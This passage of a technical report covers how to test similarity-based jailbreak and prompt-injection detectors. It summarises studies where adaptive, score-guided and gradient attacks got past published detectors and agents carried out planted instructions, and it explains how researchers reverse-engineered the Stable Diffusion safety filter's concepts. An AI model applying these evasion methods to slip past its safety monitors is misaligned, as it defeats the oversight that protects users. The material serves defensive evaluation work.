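| White-box | The encoder, the reference set and the threshold |
| Grey-box | Some of these, such as the encoder without the references |
| Black-box with scores | The similarity score of each prompt sent |
| Black-box with verdicts | Only whether each prompt passed |

Scores are more useful to an attacker than verdicts because they show whether a change brought the prompt closer to passing. But even with limited access, recent black-box methods can fool classifiers, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Attackers can also practise on a copy of the classifier. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training a model to imitate it and applying what they learned to the real filter.

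Security evaluators normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. This assumption is realistic for many similarity detectors. Alanova and colleagues' filter, for example, uses a public encoder and takes its stored attacks from a public dataset. Knowing the design can also make an attack more successful. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, which runs a model twice and compares its actions to find injected instructions. Their attack succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it.

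The evaluator also has to state the attacker's budget in queries, computing time or hours of work. A single success rate doesn't show how quickly the attacks succeeded, so reporting the rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries is more informative.

### Fixing the threshold on harmless traffic

A filter that blocks every prompt has a joint evasion rate of zero, so an attack result means little without a false positive rate. The evaluator sets the threshold on harmless prompts before the attacks begin and then leaves it unchanged. These prompts should include some that resemble harmful ones and, where possible, come from the service's own traffic, because a threshold set on tidy written instructions can flag a much larger share of what real users type.

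Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of prompts. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

NIST recommends measuring robustness and ordinary accuracy together, because a defence can improve one while worsening the other. It warns that using both measures makes defences harder to rank, since one may be more robust and another more accurate.

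### From static to adaptive tests

Static tests come first because they take little effort to run and anyone can repeat them. If a detector misses well-known attacks, there is no need for a more sophisticated test. Tests on prompts from held-out sources come next, but nobody adapts their attacks to the detector in either stage.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are developed for a particular model, in this case a language model without a separate classifier. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests on AI agents, which are systems that let a model carry out tasks using tools such as email. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent comes across instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. The agents ran on a version of Claude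 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that red teamers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time.

The red teamers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured success on another, so the attacks could not have worked only because they were fitted to the test items. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

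### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to published defences. They attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, chosen from gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of automated attacks |
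|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% success |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% success |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON in up to 95% |

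Three of the four detectors are small language models fine-tuned on attacks and harmless prompts, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues describe none of them as a similarity detector, so these rates show what adaptive testing can reveal but do not predict how well a cosine-similarity classifier would perform.

The researchers tested the detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the agent carried out the planted instruction, so the results are joint evasion rates. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and it saw the detector's score and verdict each time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

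| Detector | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries before success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped every static attack, so a test that used only static attacks would have made it look perfect. It was also the best of the four detectors under adaptive attack, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that all the detectors substantially reduce the agent's usefulness. However, their own figures show that PromptGuard reduced task completion by only two percentage points with this model, though it also gave very little protection.

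The table does not fairly rank the detectors. The researchers did not set them to the same false positive rate, and with only 80 scenarios, a rate such as 71% has a margin of error of about 10 points. They also left out some scenarios for Protect AI, because it wrongly flagged the information the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it.

A static test can make a detector look more effective than it is. Against another model, GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a detector, so each detector would have appeared to block everything. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector and in 49% to 81% with one. Evaluators should therefore always run the same attacks on the unprotected model.

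### What human testers add

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Between them, the participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered different models, tasks and defences. Of 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, the participants together beat all 29, while the search beat 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search was run only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The researchers expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably. People still found attacks where the search had found none, which is a good reason to include people in the testing.

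A contest can show that a defence can be broken, but the success rate per submission is a poor measure of how much the defence helps. On one model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks some prompts is unlikely to make the rest more than twice as effective, so the two challenges probably drew submissions of different quality.

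CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. If the same holds for detectors, evaluators could save effort by developing attacks against the strongest detector available and then trying them on others. They would still need to adapt the attacks to each detector before concluding that it could withstand them.

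### How long a test has to run

Short tests can make a weak defence look strong. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, one with no defence. They placed three secrets in a model's standing instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the responses to write the next ten.

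The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how much it leaked, and treated 0.9 as a critical failure. A response that contained all three secrets reached that score. After 25 rounds, only the unprotected model had failed critically. The other defences lasted as follows when the researchers kept going:

| Defence | Round of critical failure |
|---|---|
| Screening prompts with rules and a language model | 39 |
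| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the standing instructions top priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Blocking replies that repeat the standing instructions | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

Scores stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the earlier scores. Deep and colleagues warn against tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but by their own results, a 100-round test would have missed the failure of two defences.

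The first defence in the table is the most like a safety classifier because it uses a language model to check each prompt for injections. It failed first, but each of these figures appears to come from one run, so the order may be partly luck. The ninth configuration combined every defence except the check on replies. It leaked small fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks and never scored above 0.10, so combining imperfect defences limited the damage over that number of attacks.

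The perfect record of the check on replies may overstate its reliability, because the check blocks only replies that contain exact pieces of the standing instructions, and the scoring system also looks for exact matches. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the check without being counted as a leak. The number of attacks is also unclear, because Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would be 30,000, but give the total as 15,000. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

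The result would not apply to harmful content in any case. An operator knows the secrets in advance and can search for them, but there is no complete list of harmful replies.

### What a clean result proves

If a detector faces 300 independent attack prompts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate were $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ prompts would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the result. For 300 prompts, that is about 1%.

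A rate of 1% is a serious weakness if attackers can keep trying. Over $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, this is 63%. The next table applies both formulas to tests of different sizes.

| Prompts tested, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
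| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

An operator who wanted less than a 5% chance of any successful attack in 1,000 attempts would need an attack success rate below about 0.005% per attempt. Showing this directly would take roughly 58,000 test prompts without a single success.

These bounds hold only for new prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so they don't cover an attacker who writes a different kind of prompt. They also require the prompts to be independent. Three hundred prompts made from ten templates may contain little more information than ten prompts, because prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together.

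Adaptive attacks raise the same difficulty because each attempt builds on the previous ones, so it is safer to count whole campaigns than single attempts. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns of 500 rounds against each of their two successful defences. If three independent campaigns all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could plausibly be as high as 63%. We can see how the check on replies works and what it would miss, which is a better reason to trust it than these test results.

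Repeated attempts can also help an attacker less than the formula suggests. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each and found that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. It was lower because the agent carried out some malicious tasks easily and others seldom or never. A similarity detector gives the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a flagged prompt unchanged doesn't help. An attacker has to change the prompt, and one who learns from each verdict may do much better than independent guessing.

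### Checking that each success is real

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because automated scoring can have errors that an automated attacker learns to exploit. In one experiment, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed little about the defence. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also produced errors during the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

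Testing a classifier also requires that the rewritten prompts still be harmful. If rewriting has removed the harm, the classifier is right to let the prompt pass, and counting that as a miss makes the classifier look worse than it is.

Older research on text classifiers shows how large this error can be. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four well-known attacks that replace words with supposedly similar ones. The attacks targeted versions of the language model BERT that classified news articles by topic or judged restaurant and shop reviews, and had success rates between 14% and 93%.

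The researchers collected 100 word replacements from each attack and showed them in context to human raters, who used a seven-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at least "somewhat agree". The share of valid replacements ranged from 3% for the worst of the four attacks to 24% for the best.

Most attacks change several words, and one invalid replacement is enough to change the meaning of the text. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, the chance that three are all valid is 1.4%. Using the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks had not kept the meaning. This is an extrapolation, because the raters judged single replacements and the calculation treats them as independent. The researchers argue that the estimate is,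 if anything, too low.

Those attacks predate the current chatbots and none of them produced jailbreaks, so the figure of 96% to 99% shouldn't be applied to modern attacks. In jailbreak tests, the evaluator can also read the model's reply and check whether it fulfils the original harmful request. This check isn't possible in tests on news and reviews, or when a detector is tested without a model behind it.

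### The problem with using cosine similarity as the judge

Evaluators often check automatically that a rewrite has kept its meaning by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to consider the meaning unchanged when the cosine was higher, but a high cosine did not guarantee it. The attack with the worst ratings required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

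An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how it checks that the altered text still resembles the original. One of the four attacks changes one word at a time and compares each new version only with the previous one, so the text can drift far from the original. When the researchers made it compare every version with the original, its success rate on news articles fell from 85% to 25%.

Using embedding similarity to check that a rewrite keeps a prompt's meaning is also circular when the detector itself relies on similarity. With a threshold of 0.66, a prompt that scores 0.80 stays flagged after any rewrite whose cosine with the original is at least 0.98. If the evaluator uses the detector's own encoder and accepts only such rewrites, the detector is guaranteed to pass, and the test excludes rewrites that keep the meaning but move the embedding further.

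A looser requirement lets in rewrites that are no longer harmful. Using a different encoder helps only partly, because the encoders Tacheny compared ranked text pairs by similarity in mostly the same order.

People therefore have to judge the meaning, preferably without knowing whether the detector flagged the prompt. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed words because raters who compare two long texts tend to call them similar without looking closely. In a first trial, many raters agreed that replacing a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", preserved the meaning. The researchers then clarified the instructions and rejected raters who failed such control questions.

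### Are such determined attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence at all, rather than how much effort it takes. One objection to this kind of adaptive testing is that real attackers have limited time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, as in cryptography, from one that fails after a day on a cluster of processors.

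In practice, their attacks needed far less than that. Across the defences and models they tested with the automated search, the median number of queries before a success ranged from 13 to 110. Most searches made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries, which one person could send by hand. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the same method would probably work better today.

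It also takes only one person to find an attack. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, others can copy it without any skill. A test that assumes an average user would miss this risk, because that user may have copied an expert's prompt.

Real incidents give the objection some support. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had made simple changes, such as cropping or blurring images, rather than using optimisation. Evaluators should therefore try simple manual tricks as well as automated attacks, and a detector that stops only the simple tricks can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and regard detectors as a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

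The effort an attack takes may be a more useful measure than whether a safeguard can be broken, because it can guide a decision. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) proposes that developers have red teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then use that estimate to model how many would-be attackers would give up. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, works through this approach for a hypothetical AI assistant. The approach depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, which are hard to check.

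PIGuard raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack from 13 to 46, and in 29% of scenarios it prevented any attack from succeeding within 800 queries. That would hardly slow down an automated attacker, though it might discourage someone typing prompts by hand.

### Repeating the test and reporting weaknesses

A test result applies to one version of a detector at one time. A similarity detector needs a new test whenever its encoder, threshold or set of references changes. NIST notes that assessments can also change because attackers invent new methods, and that tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do. AISI suggests testing continuously after release, or paying outsiders for the bypasses they find.

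In computer security, outsiders who find a weakness usually tell the owner privately and allow time for a fix before publishing it. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how to apply this practice to AI in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies think programmes that reward people for reporting weaknesses, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, could help keep safeguards effective.

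Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

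Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Nasr and colleagues released their methods and examples of successful attacks, arguing that developers would otherwise keep deploying defences that only seem to work. Someone testing a single filter can usually make the same point with less risk by publishing the attack success rates and test conditions, while giving the working prompts only to the filter's owner.

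If the owner of a similarity detector adds those prompts to the reference set, sending them again doesn't show whether the detector can catch attacks it hasn't seen. The retest needs to use new attacks of the same kind and measure the false positive rate again.

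## What happens when prompts are optimised against the detector?

Detectors that rely on cosine similarity can fail almost completely when an attacker has full access to the system and optimises prompts against them. In the most direct test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026) found that HiddenDetect caught 83% of optimised jailbreaks that did not target it. When the jailbreaks did target it, it caught 4% on one model and none on another. Their own detector, which uses the order of a prompt's neighbours instead of a similarity score, still caught 76% and 85% of the jailbreaks that targeted it, but they designed that attack themselves.

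### Why a smooth score helps an attacker

A cosine-similarity score changes slightly with almost every edit to a prompt, so an attacker who can see the score can tell whether an edit helped long before the verdict changes. Against a keyword rule, the attacker learns nothing from an edit that leaves the keyword in place, because the rule treats every prompt containing it alike.

An attacker with full access can search more efficiently. The score depends smoothly on the numbers that represent the text inside the encoder or language model, so the attacker can use calculus to find which changes to those numbers would lower it fastest. This is an imperfect guide because text can only change in whole tokens, but the attacker no longer has to try edits at random. The guarantee that moving an embedding slightly cannot change the verdict gives little protection, because the attacker looks for edits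 that move it a long way.

A threshold on one cosine also leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. A hidden state in the models discussed below has thousands of entries, and the threshold restricts only its angle to one direction. A nearest-reference rule is somewhat more restrictive, because the attacker must keep the prompt's hidden state away from every stored attack.

### The prompt still has to work

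A successful attack must evade the detector and still get the model to answer the harmful request. An edit that lowers the detector's score can also garble the request or leave the model just as likely to refuse. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows how widely success at these two goals can differ. JBShield compares a prompt's hidden states with a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, and flags the prompt only if both cosine similarities reach their thresholds. Its designers had reported that attacks adapted to it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

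Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield on the same model with 100 harmful requests. When they optimised prompts only to stop the model refusing, JBShield flagged nearly all of them, and at most 6% succeeded. One version of the attack, optimised only to pass the detector, passed every time but never produced harmful output. An attack that pursued both goals succeeded with up to 53.4% of the prompts it generated. It generated prompts for only 88 requests, so at best it succeeded on 47 of the 100.

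Trying to evade a detector can also make an attack less effective against the model. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests probes that detect attempts to make a model leak protected text. When the attacker ignored the probes, 46.9% of attacks obtained the text, and the probes caught 78.2% of those. When an attacker with full access targeted both probes in use, the probes still caught 75.5% of the successful leaks, and 5.9% of all attacks leaked text undetected. These figures imply that about 24% of attacks obtained the text, so trying to evade the probes roughly halved the attack's success rate.

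Evading the detector and jailbreaking the model may conflict less for HiddenDetect, because it measures how close a model is to refusing, and jailbreaks are also designed to prevent refusal. Jiang and colleagues, who designed HiddenDetect, found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests. They warned that some adversarial prompts might evade the detector. If the detector uses a separate text encoder, the attacker instead needs a prompt that the encoder misrepresents but the language model still interprets correctly.

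### Two cosine detectors under direct attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked four existing detectors, two of which use cosines. HiddenDetect compares hidden states with a refusal vector, and GradSafe compares gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. The other two learn their decision rule from examples. HSF is an activation probe, a small neural network trained on last-layer hidden states. SaP learns the boundaries of a safe region in one layer and flags prompts that fall outside it.

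The researchers used two language models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They set each detector's threshold on 200 harmless prompts from the Dolly collection, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. They then tested the detector on 1,000 prompts, half harmless and half jailbreaks optimised against that detector. The attacker knew the model's parameters and everything about the detector.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary optimised attacks | Recall on attacks aimed at it, Llama 2 | Same, Vicuna | Joint evasion, Llama 2 | Joint evasion, Vicuna |
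|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |

On Llama 2, HiddenDetect flagged 9% of the harmless prompts but only 4% of the attacks, so a flag was evidence that a prompt was harmless. The false positive rate exceeded its 5% target partly because 200 prompts are too few to set the threshold precisely.

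The two trained detectors failed as badly as the cosine detectors, so the weakness is not specific to cosine similarity. The joint evasion rates on Llama 2 differ partly because attacks aimed at HiddenDetect obtained harmful output 81% of the time, compared with 57% for those aimed at GradSafe. This may be because evading HiddenDetect interferes less with a jailbreak, although the test was not designed to measure that.

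HiddenDetect may have failed because it compares every layer it monitors with the same refusal vector, so an attack that suppresses refusal can lower all the similarity scores at once. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to its monitoring of a single layer, which lets the attacker hide harmful behaviour in the others. Their explanation is less likely, because HiddenDetect read layers 16 to 29 in their own set-up.

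Both language models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. A newer model might refuse more of the prompts that get past the detector, which would reduce the joint evasion rate without necessarily improving the detector's recall.

### False positives on benign lookalikes

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions from people trying to prevent a crime. These lookalikes came from a dataset called OR-Bench. They kept the thresholds set on Dolly and used ordinary optimised attacks as the harmful half of the test. They repeated the test after giving each detector extra lookalikes labelled as harmless. SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge each prompt, is included for comparison.

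| Detector | False positives on ordinary prompts | False positives on lookalikes | Lookalikes, after extra examples | Recall, before and after extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 4% | 83%, 80% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 8% | 71%, 67% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 27% | 38%, 23% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 1% | 73%, 41% |
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99%, 99% |

False positives rose sharply only for HSF and SelfDefend, although the researchers describe a sharp increase for most detectors. GradSafe's false-positive rate roughly doubled, and HiddenDetect's barely changed. Extra examples reduced false positives for all five detectors, but recall also fell for every detector except SelfDefend, and SaP lost almost half of its recall.

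HiddenDetect's 6% may be too favourable because the researchers used only lookalikes that the protected model did not refuse. They considered it unfair to expect a detector that reads the model's internal state to pass the others. This excluded many of the prompts most likely to trigger a detector that looks for refusal. On lookalikes that combine images and text, HiddenDetect flagged 23% with LLaVA and 12% with Qwen-VL. Jiang and colleagues' own results were also weaker on XSTest, which includes lookalikes, with an AUC of 0.87 on LLaVA and 0.76 on Qwen-VL, below the detector's averages over all four test sets.

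Guards that rely on trained language models can make the same kind of error. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that prompt-injection guards had learned to associate words such as "ignore" with attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on *InjecGuard*'s harmless test prompts. One guard, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while another, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. These prompts are artificial, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also found that guards too often flagged harmless, security-related prompts from public sources.

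Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the threshold cannot fix both missed attacks and flagged lookalikes. This is true if the optimised attacks score lower than the lookalikes, because any threshold that catches the attacks then flags the lookalikes too. They don't report how the two groups' scores compare, so they haven't tested this directly. For HiddenDetect, the bigger problem is that an attacker who knows the new threshold can optimise the prompt further.

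### A detector that follows changes in rank

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, tracks which stored prompts lie closest to a new prompt as the language model processes it. Its reference set contains 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. The harmless ones include 200 from OR-Bench that resemble harmful prompts. The lookalikes in the test set also came from OR-Bench, which may help explain why MTK flagged only 2% of them.

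At each layer, the detector sorts all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. Suppose the four closest stored prompts are, in order, harmless, harmful, harmful and harmless. The two nearest harmless prompts have ranks 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. If they had ranked 1 and 2, the average would have been 1.5. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, so its lowest possible value is 5.5.

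This gives one number per layer, and the sequence shows how the prompt's surroundings change from layer to layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary prompts stay close to harmless ones in every layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The detector fits an isolation forest, the outlier-spotting method described earlier, to the sequences of harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose sequence is unusual enough.

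Ranks give an optimiser less feedback because a small change in the hidden state usually leaves the order of the stored prompts unchanged. An attacker can still optimise against the distances that determine the ranks, and Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks of this kind. In their main comparison, MTK caught 76% of attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. The joint evasion rates were 17% and 13%, far below those of the other detectors.

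They also varied how much weight the Llama 2 attacks gave to evasion. Recall ranged from 29% to 100%, but the attacks that evaded the detector best were not the most dangerous. The attack with the lowest recall obtained harmful output only 21% of the time, and in no setting did more than 19% of attempts both evade the detector and obtain harmful output.

These results should be treated with caution because the detector's designers built the attacks themselves, and an outsider might find a better substitute for the ranks. The designers acknowledge that a future attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts in every layer. They also calculated joint evasion from the attack's overall success rate rather than its success rate on prompts that passed the detector. Given the same figures, the true joint evasion rate on Llama 2 could be as high as 24%.

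The sample may also be smaller than the 500 prompts in the stated design. For two of the three attacks on Llama 2, 17 of the 18 reported recall figures match a whole number of prompts out of 21, which suggests that most settings were tested on about 21 prompts. If so, the 76% figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

*Beyond AUROC*, the independent study that examined the effect of stored references, tested the same detector without adaptive attacks. When the researchers set the threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, recall on ordinary optimised attacks fell from 93% to 43% on Llama 2, although this test had only 42 attacks. Zhang and colleagues also used Dolly to set the thresholds for their adaptive test, so the 76% and 85%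 would probably fall too at a threshold that real users could tolerate.

At a stricter target of 1% false positives, MTK's average recall over 12 families of published attacks was only 13% to 37%. The released version also seems to have used a favourable choice of stored prompts and other random settings. Among 50 random versions on each model, it had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2.

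Derya and Sunar also designed a detector that measures cosines with the refusal direction at several layers and positions in the prompt, and flags unusual combinations of these values. They tested it with their own attack. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation as their attack on JBShield. This is encouraging, but JBShield's designers had also reported that their detector withstood adaptive attacks.

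### Detectors that use text embeddings

The figures so far come from detectors that read a language model's internal state. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards built on text embeddings instead, and found that optimised additions to the text weakened them.

A detector can also score well while embedding some attacks very close to clean text. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three small language models to sort prompts into four classes: clean sentences, sentences with an instruction added at the start, sentences with one added at the end, and prompts obfuscated with disguised characters and other noise. They generated 10,000 examples of each class from templates, and all three models were about 99% accurate.

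Mashaido and Das then measured straight-line distances between prompt embeddings from one model, DistilBERT. Clean and obfuscated prompts were 24.34 apart on average, but the closest such pair was only 1.02 apart. Two clean prompts were typically 1.71 apart, so at least one obfuscated prompt was closer to a clean prompt than clean prompts usually are to one another. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and see it as a weakness hidden by the high accuracy.

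The closest pair is little guide to how common such overlap is, but the average distance of 24.34 and its standard deviation of 4.51 allow a rough estimate. We would expect these values if about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay among the clean ones and the rest were far away. The classifier's errors could explain much of this overlap. With four equal classes, an error rate of 0.7% would mean that 2.8% of the obfuscated prompts were misclassified if all the errors fell in that class.

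The researchers say that embeddings overlapped even where the predictions were correct, so high accuracy can hide this problem. They did not test whether anyone could exploit the overlap, so their result does not show how easily an attacker could evade the detector.

### If the attacker sees only verdicts

The tests with full access show that some prompts pass the detector and still work on the model. These prompts still exist when the attacker knows less, but they are harder to find. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Derya and Sunar tested an attacker who could see only verdicts, so their success rates do not directly apply to that case.

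HiddenDetect's refusal words and GradSafe's four reference prompts are public, so an attacker can run a private copy of either detector if the protected model is openly available. Keeping the threshold secret helps only a little, because the attacker can lower a prompt's score well below any likely threshold before sending it.

An attacker who cannot copy the system may still see its scores. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of other detectors, a search that used scores and verdicts but not gradients usually succeeded within a few dozen queries. Verdicts alone give the attacker less information, because most edits don't change them.

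One way around this is to optimise prompts against a similar detector and hope that they also work on the real one. This can fail. Leong tested 22 prompts that had been optimised to make a DeBERTa classifier label them as harmless, and found that the optimisation made classifiers with other designs rate them as more dangerous. The sample is small, and prompts may carry over more easily between detectors that share an encoder.

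An attacker who uses the detector's verdicts to search for a prompt that passes may also need to send many similar queries, which an operator can watch for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on classifiers other than prompt filters. Two query-based attacks never succeeded against its detector, which stores earlier queries, but succeeded up to 35% and 55% of the time against an older one. A prompt filter could keep a similar record, although an attacker might spread the queries over several accounts. The record also wouldn't expose an attacker who tests prompts on a private copy of the filter and sends only the finished one.

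## What is known about similarity filters in released products?

The best documented similarity filter in a released product came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It covered only sexual images and did about as well on them as trained classifiers. It also flagged 1% to 5% of ordinary photographs. Several companies document similarity filters for text, but the available miss rates come from small tests that two companies ran on their own software.

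### How the Stable Diffusion filter works

The filter checks generated images rather than prompts. It embeds each image with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and compares the result with stored embeddings of 17 words and short phrases. If the image's cosine similarity to any of these exceeds the threshold set for that word or phrase, the user gets a black image. Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, the developers could describe what to block in words and needed no example images.

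Stable Diffusion's developers published its code but did not document the safety filter. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's rule from that code. Its cosine thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. Cosines between text and images are much lower than those between texts, so these thresholds can't be compared directly with the 0.66 used in a text filter. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, a paper on a newer filter, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that images generated from everyday captions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with their own captions.

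The filter also stores three phrases that describe children. If an image is close enough to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17 phrases by 0.01, so an image can be about 0.6 degrees farther from each of those phrases and still match it.

### What the audit found

All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter let violent and gory images through. The three phrases about children only made the filter stricter about sexual content.

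The developers had released the concepts only as vectors, but Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. A list that they learned of later confirmed the results. The concepts were easy to recover because they were short, guessable phrases and the encoder was public. A reference set of long jailbreaks would be harder to guess, unless it came from a public collection.

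The filter also missed some of the sexual images it was meant to catch. Explicit images often passed when the scene contained many other details. For one such prompt, about half of the explicit images passed.

The filter also blocked eight of 15 harmless images that the researchers generated of a public figure in swimwear. It blocked none when they replaced that person with "a man", "a woman" or either of two other public figures. CLIP had placed pictures of the first public figure close to the stored concept "NSFW" (not safe for work).

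These faults need different repairs. The reference set left out violence, a gap the developers could have narrowed by adding concepts. Detailed scenes scored low because one vector has to represent everything in the image, and adding concepts would not have changed that. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of an image separately, or retraining the encoder to give explicit content more weight. The association that blocked the swimwear pictures came from the encoder, but "NSFW" is also a vague concept, and a more specific one might not have matched.

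### How often the filter makes mistakes

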